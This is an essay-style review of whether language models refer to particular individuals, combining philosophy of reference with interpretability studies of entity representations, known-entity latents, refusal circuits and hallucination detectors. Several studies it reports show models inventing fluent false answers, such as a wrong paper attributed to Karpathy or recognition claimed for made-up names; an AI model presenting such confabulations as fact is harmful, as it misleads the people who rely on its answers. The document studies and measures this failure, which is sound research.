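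In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argues against the view that a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, which is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. If the description view were right, these people would be talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel". Kripke answers that they are talking about Gödel and are wrong about him. The lecture notes *Kripke against descriptivism* add the simpler case of a man who knows only that Feynman is some physicist. He can still talk about Feynman, even though that description fits thousands of people. Kripke proposes instead that a name refers through a chain of speakers that leads back to the person who first received it.

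Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich argue that speakers in Hong Kong don't share the judgement about Gödel, and take "Gödel" in such a story to refer to Schmidt (discussed in Stanley 2008, *What Kripke Should have Said*). But the Gödel story is only one of Kripke's many arguments, and the Feynman case doesn't depend on it.

Suppose that a model learns from the world's text, which always credits Gödel with the proof. The text is the same whether or not he stole it, so the trained weights and the model's activity at "Gödel" are the same too, and no probe could reveal which man the name refers to. If Kripke is right, that depends on the history of the name, which is outside the model. What a model's words refer to is a question for philosophy of language, but experiments can test whether the model keeps mentions of one individual together and apart from mentions of everyone else.

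A good test for the experimental question needs two people with nearly the same attributes. Steve and Mark Waugh are twins from Sydney who both batted for Australia's cricket team in the 1990s, and a match report may call either of them "Waugh". The table compares this case with two easier ones and gives the activity that each possibility predicts for a pair of mentions.

| Pair of mentions | Wording | Bundle | Individual |
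|---|---|---|---|
| "Georgia" (the country) and "Georgia" (the US state) | same | different | different |
| "Rangoon" and "Yangon", two names for one city | different | same | same |
| "Waugh" (Steve) and "Waugh" (Mark) | same | nearly the same | different |

Only the Waugh row separates the individual from the bundle. The experiments below mostly concern the Georgia and Rangoon rows.

### Do a model's words refer at all?

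Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use a variation on the Gödel story to reply to the common objection that a model's words can't be about anything because it receives only strings of symbols. Some ants happen to trace a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. He has read one article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which consisted entirely of that false sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about "Peano" fits Gödel.

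So a speaker can refer to someone he has never met and knows nothing true about. This weakens the objection that a model can't refer to things because it has no experience of them. A model's training text is also more than a set of shapes, because people wrote "Peano" as part of a practice that goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think the question is whether the model belongs to a linguistic community with that practice. They think it appears to, since models use language in fairly ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

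Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that this leaves out part of Kripke's account. Kripke wrote that the receiver of a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference". Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection, suggesting that an implicit intention of the kind one would ascribe to a child may be enough. They leave open whether models can have even that. Ostertag also argues that a word's history alone is compatible with too many referents. The history of the word "water" leads back to H₂O, but every encounter with H₂O was also an encounter with oxygen, so the history can't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Names seem to have the same problem, since every encounter with the Eiffel Tower was also an encounter with its ironwork.

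Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept some of the argument's motivation. If "Peano" in a model-written biography referred to nobody, readers could not call the biography's mistakes false. But they think the argument covers only names and words for natural kinds, not words like "democracy" or "here". They also reject its notion of reference, because they think only people refer. They add that a tokenizer may cut "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and that such chunks have no history of use. The same could be said of "E", "iff" and "el" in "Eiffel". This objection is weaker against the model as a whole, because its early layers reassemble the pieces of a name.

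Other philosophers have tried to explain reference without relying on intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the example of a page from a Shakespeare biography that falls into a faulty photocopier by accident. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because it derives from a word that did. New text can inherit reference too. A program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name from its data may produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The name in that sentence refers to Obama, even though the sentence is false.

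When a model invents a thing and a name for it, copying can't explain how the model uses the name, because no earlier text used that name for that thing. Lederman and Mahowald argue that beliefs, desires and intentions would explain this behaviour more simply. According to interpretationism, one theory of mind, a system has such states if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives this theory some credence should count these cases as evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

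In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch claims that names in model output refer even if models have no mental states, because training passes on the reference of names in the training text. Green's 2025 reply, *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Koch rejects that alternative in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025). *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* disputes Koch's picture of training. It argues that training uses internet posts only as data about word sequences, much as someone might use philosophy books only to count how often "and" appears. Names in a model would then work like very detailed descriptions, and Searle's account of names would be roughly right for them. The outputs could still be true or false because the designers intended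 the system to produce true sentences.

This claim presents the bundle possibility, that a model represents only the name and a list of properties, as a fact about how models work, so it needs evidence of how they work. The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's own answers to questions about its design, and such answers mostly repeat published descriptions.

Most of this dispute doesn't depend on the values in a model's residual stream. Coelho Mollo and Millière are an exception, because in *The Vector Grounding Problem* they ask what a model's internal states are about. On their account, a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of human writers, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy can meet the second condition, since it favours states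 that lead to true answers. An entity representation of Obama could therefore be about Obama. However, training could select a bundle of properties for the same reason, so their account doesn't settle whether the model represents an individual or a bundle.

### Sorting mentions by entity

The most direct evidence comes from a clustering study by Sakata and colleagues. They tested five models (GPT-2, Llama-2 in two sizes, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B) on 164,516 sentences in which each name is labeled with the entity it refers to. The labels cover 7,877 entities, which appear under 24,289 different wordings.

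They measured the difficulty of a name in two ways. Ambiguity is the entropy of what a wording refers to. "Ohio" refers to the state 198 times in the data and to the river 12 times, which gives an entropy of about 0.22 with natural logarithms. "Oxford" refers to the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each, for an entropy of about 1.20. Variability measures how different an entity's names look:

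$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{L(m_i,m_j)}{\max(|m_i|,|m_j|)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of names, $|m_i|$ is the length of name $i$, and $L$ is the fewest single-character edits that turn one name into the other. "Emmy" becomes "Emmys" with one edit, and the longer name has five characters, so this pair scores 0.2. "Emmy" and "Emmy Awards" score 7/11, or 0.64.

To see whether the model sorts mentions by entity, Sakata and colleagues averaged the vectors of all mentions of each entity and then assigned every mention to the nearest average. Call the mentions that land nearest to entity $e$'s average its cluster, and the mentions that really refer to $e$ its class. Then

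$$\text{purity}(e)=\frac{|\text{cluster}(e)\cap\text{class}(\hat e)|}{|\text{cluster}(e)|},\qquad \text{inverse purity}(e)=\frac{|\text{cluster}(e)\cap\text{class}(e)|}{|\text{class}(e)|}$$

where $\hat e$ is the most common entity in the cluster, normally $e$ itself. Purity falls when strangers get into a cluster, and inverse purity falls when an entity's own mentions end up elsewhere.

Suppose that ten mentions all read "Obama", six referring to Barack and four to Michelle. All six of Barack's mentions and two of Michelle's lie nearest to Barack's average, so his cluster has eight members. Its purity, the share of its members that are his, is 6/8 = 0.75, and its inverse purity, the share of his mentions that it contains, is 6/6 = 1. Michelle's cluster contains only her other two mentions, so its purity is 2/2 = 1 and its inverse purity is 2/4 = 0.5. The study combines the two measures into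 an F1 score, $2PI/(P+I)$, which is 0.86 for Barack and 0.67 for Michelle. Weighted over all ten mentions, purity and inverse purity are both 0.8. If the activity tracked only the wording, all ten vectors would be identical and Michelle could not have a cluster of her own.

This measure can mislead in a space with thousands of dimensions, where even random vectors score almost perfectly because each average includes the mention being tested. With so many dimensions, that small contribution is enough to make a mention's own average the nearest one. Compressing the vectors to 20 dimensions avoids this problem. Random vectors then score close to zero, while Llama-2 7B still scores 0.90. A linear classifier trained to identify the entity from the same 20 numbers also scored about 0.9.

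They plotted F1 against difficulty and summarised each curve by the area under it. In their best layers, the five models scored 0.8–0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66–0.8 for variable ones, well above static word vectors. In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rises sharply between layers 0 and 8, and the score for variable names also rises, from 0.30 to 0.81. The score for variable names then falls in layers 16 and 32, perhaps because the model is by then computing the next word.

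In the ambiguous-name result, the same name leads to different activity for different entities, so the model represents more than the name, at least in the middle of the network. It may still represent only a list of properties. The two Georgias differ in nearly every property, and Barack and Michelle Obama differ in many important ones, so a model that stored only properties would also separate them. Sakata and colleagues note that their method can't detect a confusion between two entities if one is missing from the data. Their data has fewer than 8,000 entities, so for most people in it, the most similar person is probably missing.

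They also inserted mention vectors into Llama-2 13B and asked it which of two entities, such as San Diego or San Francisco, each vector referred to. The model chose correctly about 74% of the time with vectors from early layers, compared with 50% by chance. So it can use the vectors to tell the entities apart, though not reliably. It was only slightly more accurate for entities whose vectors formed cleaner clusters, with a correlation of 0.18.

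### When one entity has very different names

Models do not represent only the individual, because the form of the name affects how well they perform. All the models in the clustering study did noticeably worse when name variability exceeded 0.8. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 on the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, which also appears in the data as "Taugrés".

The model's answers show the same weakness. Sakata and colleagues picked 20 organisations that each have similar-looking names (variability up to 0.3) and 20 that each have very different-looking ones (0.7 or more). They asked Llama-2 7B to complete sentences such as "[X] was founded in", using each of an organisation's names as X. On average, the most common answer came up 71% of the time for organisations with similar names and 39% of the time for those with very different ones.

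The model often gives different founding dates or headquarters for the same organisation, depending on which name the prompt uses. That counts strongly against the idea that it looks up answers in a single record for each individual. However, the comparison is small, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Organisations with very different names may be more obscure, or some of their names may be old ones that few texts use. In that case the model may not know that "Taugrés" is a name of Saski Baskonia. A person who had never learned this would also give inconsistent answers, even if they understood what an individual team is.

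The clustering score for variable names is still well above what wording alone would produce, and some single neurons respond to one person under several names. Some of the activity therefore stays tied to the entity when its name changes.

### Writing out a name from a single state

Morand and colleagues test the wording more directly by having a model write out a name from the state of the name's last token. The trained prompt they use is a single vector shared by all names at a given layer, so the information about any particular name has to come from the state.

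Errors are more informative than successes, because when a model reproduces a name correctly, the state could contain the spelling, the identity of the entity or both. Morand and colleagues list 20 errors drawn at random from those made by Phi-2, a Microsoft model with about 2.7 billion parameters. Some are spelling errors, such as "GLIS" for "IGLS" and "Hlad" for "Lahd", where the state seems to contain letters or word pieces without their order. Other errors replace a person with someone similar. "Ole Einar Bjorndalen", a Norwegian biathlete, becomes "Bjorn Dæhlie", a Norwegian cross-country skier, and "Kim Pan Keun" becomes "Lee Dong-kook", another South Korean footballer. One would expect such replacements if the state contained a list of properties that was not specific enough to identify one person.

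In a few cases the model changed the wording but kept the entity. "Rangoon" came out as "Yangon" and "Major" as "John Major". These count as failures because the scoring requires an exact match, but they are the best evidence in the list that a state can represent more than a name's spelling. In another case, "M. Waugh", presumably Mark, came out as "J. Waugh". The model kept the surname but got the initial wrong, and the initial is the only part of the name that distinguishes him from his twin.

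These twenty errors suggest that a single state mixes wording, attributes and identity, in proportions that vary from name to name, but errors from one layer of one model can't show how common each kind is. The better results for common names fit this, because a model's list of properties for a famous entity, such as the Eiffel Tower, is detailed enough to describe only one thing. For a well-known unique object, the difference between representing such a list and representing the individual may therefore have no practical effect. The difference has a large effect for a minor footballer when the model represents little more than his nationality and sport.

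Morand and colleagues also applied their method to every token of a text and called the result the Entity Lens. It shows which entity a state would produce if the model had to name one. On "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the lens produces "Paris" for "City of Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" for "landmark". Neither name appears in the text, so the model got from a description to an entity. But when they used the same trained vector at every layer, "Paris" first appeared at layer 26 of 32 and "Eiffel Tower" only at layer 32. By then a state mostly encodes what comes next, and "the Eiffel Tower" is a natural continuation of the phrase. The lens may be picking up a prediction rather than the model's representation of what "landmark" refers to.

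A version of the lens with access to the whole text has another problem. On "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", it produces "Mandelbrot" at "latter", but also at most of the neighbouring words, and at some layers even at "and", before the name has occurred. The result at "latter" is therefore weak evidence that the model represents whom the word refers to.

Morand and colleagues say that models can represent and manipulate entities that they did not see in training. Their evidence comes from the setting where the model can copy from the original sentence. The model succeeded on 93% of names but on at most 19% of random three-token sequences, even though copying three tokens should be easy in either case. This shows that the model recognises where a name begins and ends, even when the name is unfamiliar. But a model needs only the wording of a new name to copy it correctly,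 so the test can't show whether it is also keeping track of a new individual about whom it so far knows only the name, as in Lederman and Mahowald's invented cases.

### Mary Mallon and Mary Mallan

A small 2026 experiment tested how changing one letter of a name affects a model. Mary Mallon, known as Typhoid Mary, was a cook who spread typhoid without having symptoms. The researcher described a fictional disease outbreak to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, named a suspected source, and asked whether the information was enough to start public health action. The suspect was either Mary Mallon, someone with a one-letter variant of her surname (Mallan, Mallen or Mallun), or one of 33 people with common American names. The prompts also varied the suspect's job, symptoms and laboratory result, and whether the disease was typhoid or cholera.

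"Mary Mallon" made a yes clearly more likely, while the common names and the near misses made little difference to the model's answer. Changing "Mary" to "Jane" also removed the effect, so the model was responding to the combination of first name and surname, as it must to tell Michael Jordan from other Michaels and Jordans. The researcher then used activation patching to find where the effect begins. The tokenizer splits the surname into "Mall" and "on", and replacing the activity at "on" in layers 0 to 5 with activity from the "Mallan" prompt removed the whole effect. In later layers the effect spread to the following tokens, and by layer 17 more than 90% of it had reached the position where the model gives its answer.

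Changing one letter of the name removed the effect, so the correct spelling gives the model access to stored knowledge about Mallon, and the effect doesn't come from how similar the names look. The effect was largest with a positive laboratory result and sometimes vanished with a negative one. For cholera, the name had more effect when the suspect had symptoms. For typhoid, it had more effect when the cook had no symptoms, which matches the historical Mallon. When the model could answer freely, her name moved isolation and quarantine to the top of its list of measures, whatever the laboratory result.

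These results fit well with the idea that the model represents only a name and a list of properties. "Cook", "typhoid" and "no symptoms" are attributes of Mallon, and the name had the most effect when the prompt matched them. Nothing in the results requires the model to treat her as a particular woman. The outbreak was fictional, and little in the prompt besides the name suggested that the suspect was the historical cook, but the model's answer still shifted. The experiment covers one model and one type of prompt, so the details may not carry over to others. A sharper test would name the suspect Mary Mallon but give her a recent birth date and a different home town. If the model tracks individuals, the effect should then disappear.

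## How does a model register whether it knows an entity?

Changing one letter of Mary Mallon's name kept Llama 3.1 8B from using what it had stored about her. That experiment doesn't show whether the model had an internal signal that "Mary Mallan" was unfamiliar. Such a signal would matter because a model asked about an unfamiliar person can either decline to answer or make something up, and an invented answer reads as fluently as a true one.

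In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They found sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that respond to known entities of many types and others that respond to unknown ones.

### Finding the latents

They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the model complete sentences about them, such as where a player was born or who directed a film. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the other entities. The labels are approximate, since a model can guess some attributes correctly, or know an entity but fail on the few attributes in the test.

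They then applied SAEs to the residual stream at the last token of each name. For each latent $j$, they calculated the fraction of known entities on which it was active, $f_j^{\text{known}}$, and the same fraction for unknown entities. The difference is the latent's separation score:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}, \qquad s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

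A latent active on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would have a known score of 0.75. But it might respond only to basketball stars. To find general latents, Ferrando and colleagues scored each one separately on players, films, cities and songs, and judged it by its worst result:

$$\text{known-entity latent} = \arg\max_j \, \min_{t} \, s_{j,t}^{\text{known}}$$

where $t$ runs over the four types. They chose the unknown-entity latent in the same way, and left out any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens.

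In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9 of 26. The latents that worked best across all four types were also in the middle layers. This fits subject enrichment, since a model can hardly register that a name brings up facts before it has combined the name's tokens. The best known-entity latent was active on "Michael Jordan", "San Francisco", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the best unknown-entity latent was active on "Michael Joordan", "Anthon", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

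### Turning refusals into invented answers, and the reverse

The SAEs came from the base version of Gemma 2, which had only learned to predict text. The chat version was also fine-tuned on conversations, including examples of declining to answer. If the chat model uses the latents to decide whether to decline, steering with them should change its behaviour.

For each entity type, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the model declined to answer some of them. When they added the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream, it declined nearly all of them, and also declined a question about a well-known basketball player.

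Steering in the other direction worked less well. The model declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, and invented an answer once the researchers amplified the known-entity latent. Over the full set of questions, though, this lowered refusals only slightly. A different intervention had a larger effect. The researchers changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along the unknown-entity direction $d$ (a row vector of length 1):

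$$W \leftarrow W - W d^{\top} d$$

Refusals then fell sharply. This is better evidence than the steering results that the model normally relies on the direction, because the steering was about twice as large as the residual stream. In one example, the unsteered model answered Berlin when asked where Leo Barnhorst was born. At a steering strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to real-time information. At 500, it called him a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it produced a garbled instruction about baseball.

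Because the latents came from the base model, fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The signal is less strongly connected to what the model writes about its own knowledge. When asked directly whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only a little.

### The effect on attention

The latents also affect factual recall. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues identified attention heads that copy attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Amplifying the unknown-entity latent at a famous name reduced this attention, and amplifying the known-entity latent at an unknown name increased it. So the signal appears to control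 how much information later layers take from the name, as well as whether the chat model declines to answer.

They repeated the work in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. To check the effect on attention, they compared each latent with ten random SAE latents at the same strength and counted how often the difference was statistically significant. They also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which the models should not know, though some titles may have appeared in their training text.

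| Model | Known latent raised attention more than random latents | Unknown latent lowered attention more than random latents | New songs on which the known latent was active | New songs on which the unknown latent was active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 13.4% | 76% |

The findings replicated, but unevenly. The top unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B barely affected attention, although the second-best one passed 9 of 10 tests. In Llama, the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals. In both Gemma models, the unknown-entity latent did not activate on nearly half of the new songs, so its inactivity is weak evidence that a model knows something.

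### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

These experiments don't explain how a single latent could respond to every unknown name, since a model can't have learned a separate response to each one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic suggested an answer in the Transformer Circuits Thread after tracing the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a method related to the SAE to split the model's activity into features, which play the same role as SAE latents, and then calculated which features raise or lower the activity of others on a given prompt.

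Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball, a reasonable guess since a sport nearly always comes next. But when a user asked it in conversation which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so the model leans toward declining by default. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a feature for first names in general, activate "unfamiliar name" features, which promote declining further. These features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

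"Michael Jordan" turns them off. The name activates features specific to Jordan, which activate more general known-entity and known-answer features, and those suppress the "can't answer" group. As a simplified formula,

$$\text{decline} = \text{ReLU}(\text{default} + \text{unfamiliar name} - \text{known entity})$$

On this account, the model can treat Michael Batkin as unknown without any stored information about him, because failing to recognise him is enough.

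The researchers tested this account by amplifying and inhibiting features. When they amplified the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited these features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball". However, amplifying the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

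The same circuit can produce a false answer when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher at Anthropic, it declined. Karpathy's name had activated some of the known-entity features, more weakly than Jordan's did but enough to suppress declining, so the model produced a plausible paper from his field. Inhibiting those features strongly enough made the model decline the Karpathy question too.

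### Do other models decline by default?

Many models probably register whether they know an entity but make little use of that signal when deciding whether to answer. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about famous, obscure and invented athletes. The models' internal activity separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, yet in 2,520 answers they declined only twice and hedged once.

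Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models from five families and found an order of events almost opposite to the one in Claude. They compared the score $z$ of the best token for starting an answer with the score of the best token for admitting ignorance:

$$\Delta = \max_{t \in \text{answer}} z_t - \max_{t \in \text{decline}} z_t$$

When $\Delta$ is positive, the model nearly always answers. Splitting $\Delta$ into contributions from individual attention heads and MLPs shows that the components favouring answering act in earlier layers, while those favouring declining act later and are often too weak to cancel the earlier contributions. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Amplifying the components that favour answering tenfold removed nearly all mistaken refusals, but amplifying those that favour declining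 a thousandfold hardly reduced mistaken answers.

This result doesn't directly contradict the account of Claude, because the questions were different. Some had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the answer. Such questions may be about familiar entities, and a familiar name makes Claude, too, less likely to decline to answer. The result does suggest that a strong default towards declining comes from how a company fine-tunes its chat model and shouldn't be expected in every language model.

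A model may also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to the entity. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, including 153 obscure ones about facts that were probably in its training data. The model got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and declined none of them. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. The model had apparently learned to decline when a question seemed to be about recent events.

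Kazei also found a direction in Qwen that makes the model begin its reply with a typical refusal opening, such as "As". Intervening with it produced such an opening on every question, but only about a third of the replies went on to be refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same word, without intervening on its internal state, produced refusals just as often. The direction seems to control how the reply begins and to have little to do with what the model knows. The refusal counts in Gemma raise a similar concern because they came from matching stock phrases, but the attention results make it less serious because they show that the latents affect factual recall itself.

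### Familiar wording

A "known" latent might respond to familiar strings of tokens. "Yellow Submarine" is a common phrase and "Turquoise Submarine" isn't, so a latent that measured only how predictable each token is would also distinguish them.

Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a large sample of web text and found that the correlation between their latents' activity and the probability of the current token never exceeded 0.07 in any of the three models. That counts against the simplest version of the objection, but the test isn't very sensitive, because the latents are active on at most 2.6% of tokens and a signal that is nearly always zero can't correlate strongly with most other variables. Tokens did tend to be less predictable where the unknown-entity latents were active.

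Brzezinka designed a better test by including real but obscure entities. For each of four types (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), the dataset has 42 famous names, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones that look like ordinary Polish names. One of the measures describes how concentrated the activity of a layer's MLP neurons is:

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

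where $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$. The IPR, or inverse participation ratio, is 1 if a single neuron has all the activity and $1/n$ if $n$ neurons share it equally. Brzezinka read it at the end of the question, several tokens after the name, which makes it less sensitive to the spelling of the name itself.

The better of two concentration measures separated famous from invented athletes with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.98, depending on the model. AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because Brzezinka picked the best layer each time, shuffled labels could reach about 0.71, which is still far below the real scores.

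Famous and obscure athletes, all with real names, were just as easy to separate, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00, so the signal can't depend only on invented names looking odd. But obscure athletes also differed from invented ones, with scores of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models should know almost nothing about either group. The low end of that range is no better than shuffled labels, but the high end suggests that wording makes some difference. The models may also have read a little about the obscure athletes.

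The signal carried over to new types of entity. Linear probes trained on one type and tested on another had an average AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. The only large drops involved cities, where the question began with "what" instead of "who". When Brzezinka used the same question for people and cities, probes trained on writers identified famous cities almost perfectly. Probes trained on cities still did somewhat worse on writers, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.98.

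Current commercial models also sometimes mistake plausible but unfamiliar names for familiar ones. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of made-up names. This evidence comes from the models' answers rather than their internal activity, and some of the made-up names may belong to real people.

### Fame without facts

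In most of these experiments, the famous entities are also the ones the model knows most about. The smallest of the Polish models is an exception. Its activity separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUC of 0.95, but it gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes. The larger models, with 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters, gave fully correct answers about 2, 10 and 19. This grading was harsh, and a model failed on an athlete if any of its five answers contained a wrong detail or was cut off by the length limit. A more lenient grader passed 6, 16, 24 and 33 athletes, from the smallest model to the largest. Under either standard, factual accuracy rose steeply with model size, while the familiarity signal was already near its maximum in the smallest model.

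A typical false answer correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but listed a world championship he never won. Among the famous athletes, Brzezinka found no measure that reliably separated correct answers from false ones. A probe on the largest model reached 0.93, but only nine athletes in that test had false answers.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, explain this using Barack Obama as an example. The association between Obama and Chicago helps a model answer correctly that he studied there, but it can also lead the model to answer falsely that he was born there. The two cases should look much alike inside the model, because in both it recalls something strongly connected with Obama.

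To test this, they blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name and measured how much the model's output changed. They called a wrong answer associated if it depended on the name more than the average right answer did. Llama-3-8B produced 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Detectors that used the model's internal activity or its confidence separated unassociated errors from right answers with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but their AUCs for associated errors were only 0.48 to 0.69. Similarly, after being trained to decline, the model declined 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

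Part of this result is unsurprising, because associated errors are by definition selected for resembling right answers in how they use attention. But the two were also similar at the name, where the residual stream was about equally large for both and up to 5% smaller for unassociated errors. Associated errors were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 1% of answers about the least-viewed. A model therefore has more material about famous subjects to use in both right answers and convincing wrong ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) points to a likely reason. Every text about a famous bridge repeats its name, but few mention the year it opened, so a model becomes familiar with the name long before it learns the year.

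Some models have a separate signal about whether an answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues found a latent in an earlier Gemma chat model that separated upcoming right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Kazei compared probes for correctness with classifiers that saw only the question. On the 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best classifier by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. On two standard trivia datasets, the advantage for Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points, and most of it remained when Kazei moved the probe to a different dataset. Meta had trained the Llama 3 models to decline questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. That training may explain Llama's larger advantage, but results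 from one model aren't enough to establish this.

The "known" latents are therefore best understood as signals of familiarity, which usually comes with knowledge but doesn't guarantee any given fact.

### Do detectors of invented entities transfer?

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in the training texts and labelled it as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also made small adjustments to the model's weights reached 0.90. The best-known alternative, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning, reached 0.71.

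The best detectors caught about 70% of invented entities when set to a level that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues also used the detectors to stop a model before it gave a false answer, but reducing errors meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers. The detectors also flagged wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which contain no invented people or places, so they must respond to something broader than unfamiliar names.

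Detectors trained on one of five models worked almost as well on text by the other four, with an AUC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on text by the detector's own model. To check a text by Mistral with a Llama detector, the researchers fed the text into Llama and read only Llama's activity, so the result doesn't show that the two models share an internal signal. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports similar transfer between Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Smaller detector models did worse there on text by stronger ones, since a small model can't distinguish an invented entity from a real one that was absent from its training data.

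A stronger test would apply the weights of Llama's probe to Mistral's residual stream. *Grounding Probes* (2026) did not try this with its own detectors and predicts that it would fail, because nothing aligns the two models' internal coordinates. The experiments show that many models have some internal signal that a linear probe can use to detect invented entities, but they do not show whether the signal has a similar form in each model.

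### Agreement on a category

Gemma, Llama and Claude all have internal signals for known entities, but this is not evidence that they represent the same entities alike. In Gemma, the same known-entity latent activates for Michael Jordan, San Francisco and "Yellow Submarine". Two models could both have such a latent and still represent Jordan in completely different ways.

Even a perfect known-entity latent provides at most one bit of information about which entity is named, while singling out one of the 34,734 entities in the Gemma dataset takes $\log_2 34{,}734 \approx 15$ bits. The circuit in Claude includes some features specific to Michael Jordan and others that respond to known entities in general. The agreement between models concerns the general features. One would also most expect agreement on these, since a model can learn to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones from thousands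 of entities but can learn to recognise Jordan only from text about him.

Whether an entity is known also depends on the model. A Polish model may recognise a ski jumper who never appeared in an American model's training data, and both models' signals would be correct. A model trained on enough cricket reports would recognise both Steve and Mark Waugh, so its known-entity latent would respond to each twin without distinguishing them.

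## What does the natural abstraction account predict about unique objects?

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different minds in the same world learn approximately the same concepts, because some short summaries of the world are useful to almost anything that has to predict it. This gives a reason to expect models to agree about particular entities, and not only about which ones are familiar.

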